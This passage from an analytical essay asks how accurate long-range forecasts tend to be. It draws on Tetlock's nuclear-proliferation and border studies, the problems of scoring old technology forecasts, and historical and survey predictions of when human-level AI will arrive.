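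When nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of nuclear proliferation, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters, so their results didn't come from predicting proliferation everywhere. Their worst forecast was probably for Iran. In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that experts gave Iran an average chance of 52% over 25 years. Iran hadn't declared a bomb by the deadline.

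Daniel Treisman, a political scientist, responded to the study by suggesting that the difference arises because every country has to go through much the same steps to build a bomb, while borders change for reasons particular to each place. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, adds that nuclear proliferation is technical enough that a well-informed newspaper reader could miss something important. Both explanations came after the results, so they need testing on other subjects. If they are right, forecasting AGI looks more like forecasting border changes than nuclear proliferation, because there is no agreed list of the steps that lead to AGI.

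The study has serious weaknesses, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Three countries account for all the nuclear changes. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 3% had to put zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Tetlock had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI has changed faster, so 25-year forecasts about it will probably be less accurate than these.

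### How much does the lead time matter?

Another measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Nuclear experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the other forecasters' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

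Those numbers are surprisingly high compared with results from much shorter forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, the later tournament in which Tetlock's team found the superforecasters, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. On the same measure, ordinary participants did about as well as chance a little over a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did four months before the close. These figures come from an unpublished report that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy cites in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

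People almost certainly cannot foresee a border change 25 years away better than an event next year. The choice of questions can affect forecasters' scores more than two extra decades of lead time. Tournament organisers choose questions whose answers are in doubt, whereas Tetlock's lists mixed likely cases with unlikely ones. A forecaster could do well on the nuclear list by seeing that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power.

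The same problem affects any chart of accuracy by lead time on a forecasting platform. Five-year questions tend to cover different subjects from one-month questions, so a difference in scores may come from the subject rather than the lead time. Metaculus launched only in 2015, so hardly any of its resolved questions can have been open for ten years. Its two main questions about general AI date from 2020 and were still open in October 2026, so its long-range forecasts of AGI, which matter most here, can't be scored yet.

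People also make a predictable mistake when they extend a forecast to a longer period. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that their forecasters' answers differed from this rule by eight percentage points on average, and that people who started at 10% or more mostly raised their later forecasts too little. Nuclear experts came closest to the rule.

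The rule is a useful check on AGI forecasts. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance in the next four years and assumes a constant rate, she has to give it 88% within 24 years. She could reasonably say 50% instead if she thinks present methods will either work soon or stop improving, but without such a reason her two forecasts are inconsistent.

### Why old technology forecasts are hard to score

Technology forecasting has no record as good as Tetlock's for politics. In work for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for one. He found a few studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, including Fye et al. (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018), but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them. He then commissioned a follow-up, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from that too.

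His reasons apply to most old forecasts:

- **The wording is vague.** Somebody predicted in 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced "to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but nobody can say whether that counts.
- **The facts are hard to find.** A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Sources give figures for other years, and they don't agree on what a city is.
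- **The forecaster gave no probability.** Being right half the time is good calibration for someone who was 50% sure and terrible for someone who was 90% sure.
- **There is nothing to compare with.** A high hit rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy, and few studies asked ordinary people the same questions or extended the existing trend.
- **Nobody had much reason to be accurate.** Even the organisers of the best-known exercises seem never to have gone back to check.
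- **The causes are unclear.** If one method did better, the study usually can't show that the method was responsible.
- **The forecasts may be unlike today's.** People now have different methods, training and questions.

Even a precise forecast can be scored in more than one way. A 1972 forecast said that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so a strict judge would call the forecast wrong, while a more lenient one would accept it because it was within 3%. The follow-up study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which made this forecast's date about five years too early.

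The way a judge scores ambiguous forecasts can change the result of a whole study. In a hypothetical set of 100 old forecasts, 40 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 30 are ambiguous. The hit rate is 40% if the ambiguous ones count as wrong, 57% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as right. All three methods are defensible, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which one the judge used.

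The choice of forecasts affects the result just as much. Writers can make long-range forecasting look reliable or hopeless by picking a few successes or failures. Selection also affects the record of short-range AI forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list by the blogger jessicata, shows that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but jessicata notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from it. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had expected too little. Both findings can be right, because jessicata's list consists of bold public claims, while Todd's includes forecasts from people who were asked for them.

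### Has AGI always been twenty years away?

Researchers have often joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) provides the best-known evidence, drawn from a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most commonly 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

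Armstrong and Sotala's other main finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, turned out to be a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" was one of the options. An expert who gave an argument counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion could count as an expert. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

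Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everybody else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AGI in 10 to 25 years, probably in part because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it. Only about a third of all the predictions fall in that range, so the habit of predicting AGI in about twenty years is weaker than the joke suggests. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse.

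A bigger problem with using these predictions as a record of failure is that most of them are fairly recent. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found almost no relationship between the year of a prediction and the number of years it looked ahead (a correlation of 0.13), but most of its data came from the decade or two before it was written. A prediction made in 2010 that AI would arrive in 20 years may still turn out to be correct. The data therefore can't show that people kept moving the date back for half a century.

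The oldest predictions fared badly. All six from before 1980 expected AI sooner than the 30-year median for the whole set, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But six is a very small sample, and those six people may have been unusual. The 67 British and American computer scientists polled by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1972 were much more cautious. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 1% chose ten years for human-level machine intelligence, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. That last group was the largest, and it hasn't been proved wrong. The published figures add up to only 62%, so some people may not have answered, or the figures may be numbers of people rather than percentages.

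Public statements probably make the field look more optimistic than it was. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that median dates from surveys are about ten years later than those from voluntary public predictions. People who expect AI early have more reason to announce it, and someone compiling predictions may record "AI by 2030" but ignore "not before 2030".

By 2018 there were about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, and Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the subject. Some of the oldest predictions have already failed because their dates passed without human-level AI. Predictions of later dates can't be judged yet, and surveys that gave probabilities for a range of years can be checked only for the years that have passed. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about 550 people, many of them AI researchers, when machines would be able to carry out most human professions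 as well as a typical person. The median answers from the 170 responses were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Machines couldn't do this by 2022, but that was the likely outcome whether the true chance was 10% or 1%, so it is very weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy.

Forecasters' revisions provide some evidence in the meantime. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is now 2027, gave 2070 as his median for AGI, according to Lifland and colleagues. The difference between the two milestones doesn't explain a 43-year gap, so at least one of those dates must be badly wrong, even though he is one of the most careful forecasters in the field.

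The longest useful record of AI forecasts that can be checked against real results is the 2016 survey of 32 tasks, followed by Brooks's predictions from 2018. Neither goes back much more than ten years.

### What share of human work can AI do?

Some forecasts can never be scored, such as those in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). The researchers surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked what percentage of human tasks, defined as all the unique tasks that people are paid to do, AI could feasibly do at that time, in five years and in ten. The median answers were 21.5% for 2018, 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028.

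The 2023 forecast's target date has passed, but nobody can tell whether it was right. There is no list of all the unique tasks in the economy, and the share AI can do depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If a list has 100 tasks and AI can do 30 of them, the share is 30%. Splitting ten of those 30 into five smaller tasks each produces a list of 140 tasks, of which AI can do 70, so the share rises to 50% without any change in AI. Counting hours of work instead of tasks would give yet another answer.

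Even the figure for 2018, then the present, was an opinion. Respondents could in principle have observed the state of AI that year, but they had no source to look it up in, so they estimated it. If two people disagree about where AI is today, their forecasts for 2028 may differ for that reason alone.

The survey's median respondent also gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of human tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068). Checking these dates, like checking the percentages, requires measuring the share of human tasks AI can do, so they are less precise than they look. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them.

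Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked some questions that are easier to check. One was whether the computing power used to train leading models would keep doubling every 3.5 months for another five years, which anyone with the right data can check. Others were about a few events due within three years, such as an AI beating a professional team at the video game Dota 2. These questions are narrower, and we learn much less from them about how AI will change work. A forecaster could get answers that are both useful and checkable by naming 50 particular jobs and asking which of them an employer will be able to hand over to AI by a given date.

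### Is short-range skill a good guide?

With so few long-range results, the obvious alternative is to trust forecasters who have been right over shorter periods. Tetlock and colleagues argue that ignoring such records makes sense only if we are certain the future will have nothing in common with the past. Their data give this approach some support. Nuclear experts were better than the other forecasters at five years and still better at 25, while border experts had no advantage at either distance.

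That evidence comes from only two subjects, though, and forecasters need skill in the subject they are forecasting. Superforecasters earned their name mostly on questions about politics and economics, and in the 2022 tournament they predicted AI test results less accurately than specialists did. Across all the short-range questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so their overall records give no reason to prefer either group's view of the distant future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't settle the groups' disagreement about long-run threats such as AI, and both stayed close to their original views. For AI dates, even a few years' record on AI questions is a better guide than a general record.

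When forecasts are about a single dramatic event, a good record can suddenly become a bad one if the event happens. In 1997 Tetlock asked his forecasters for the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear experts said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while forecasters with less knowledge of the subject said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts have the better score. If somebody had used one before 2007, the experts' average Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others. Similarly, people who think AGI is far off will have the better record every year until it arrives.
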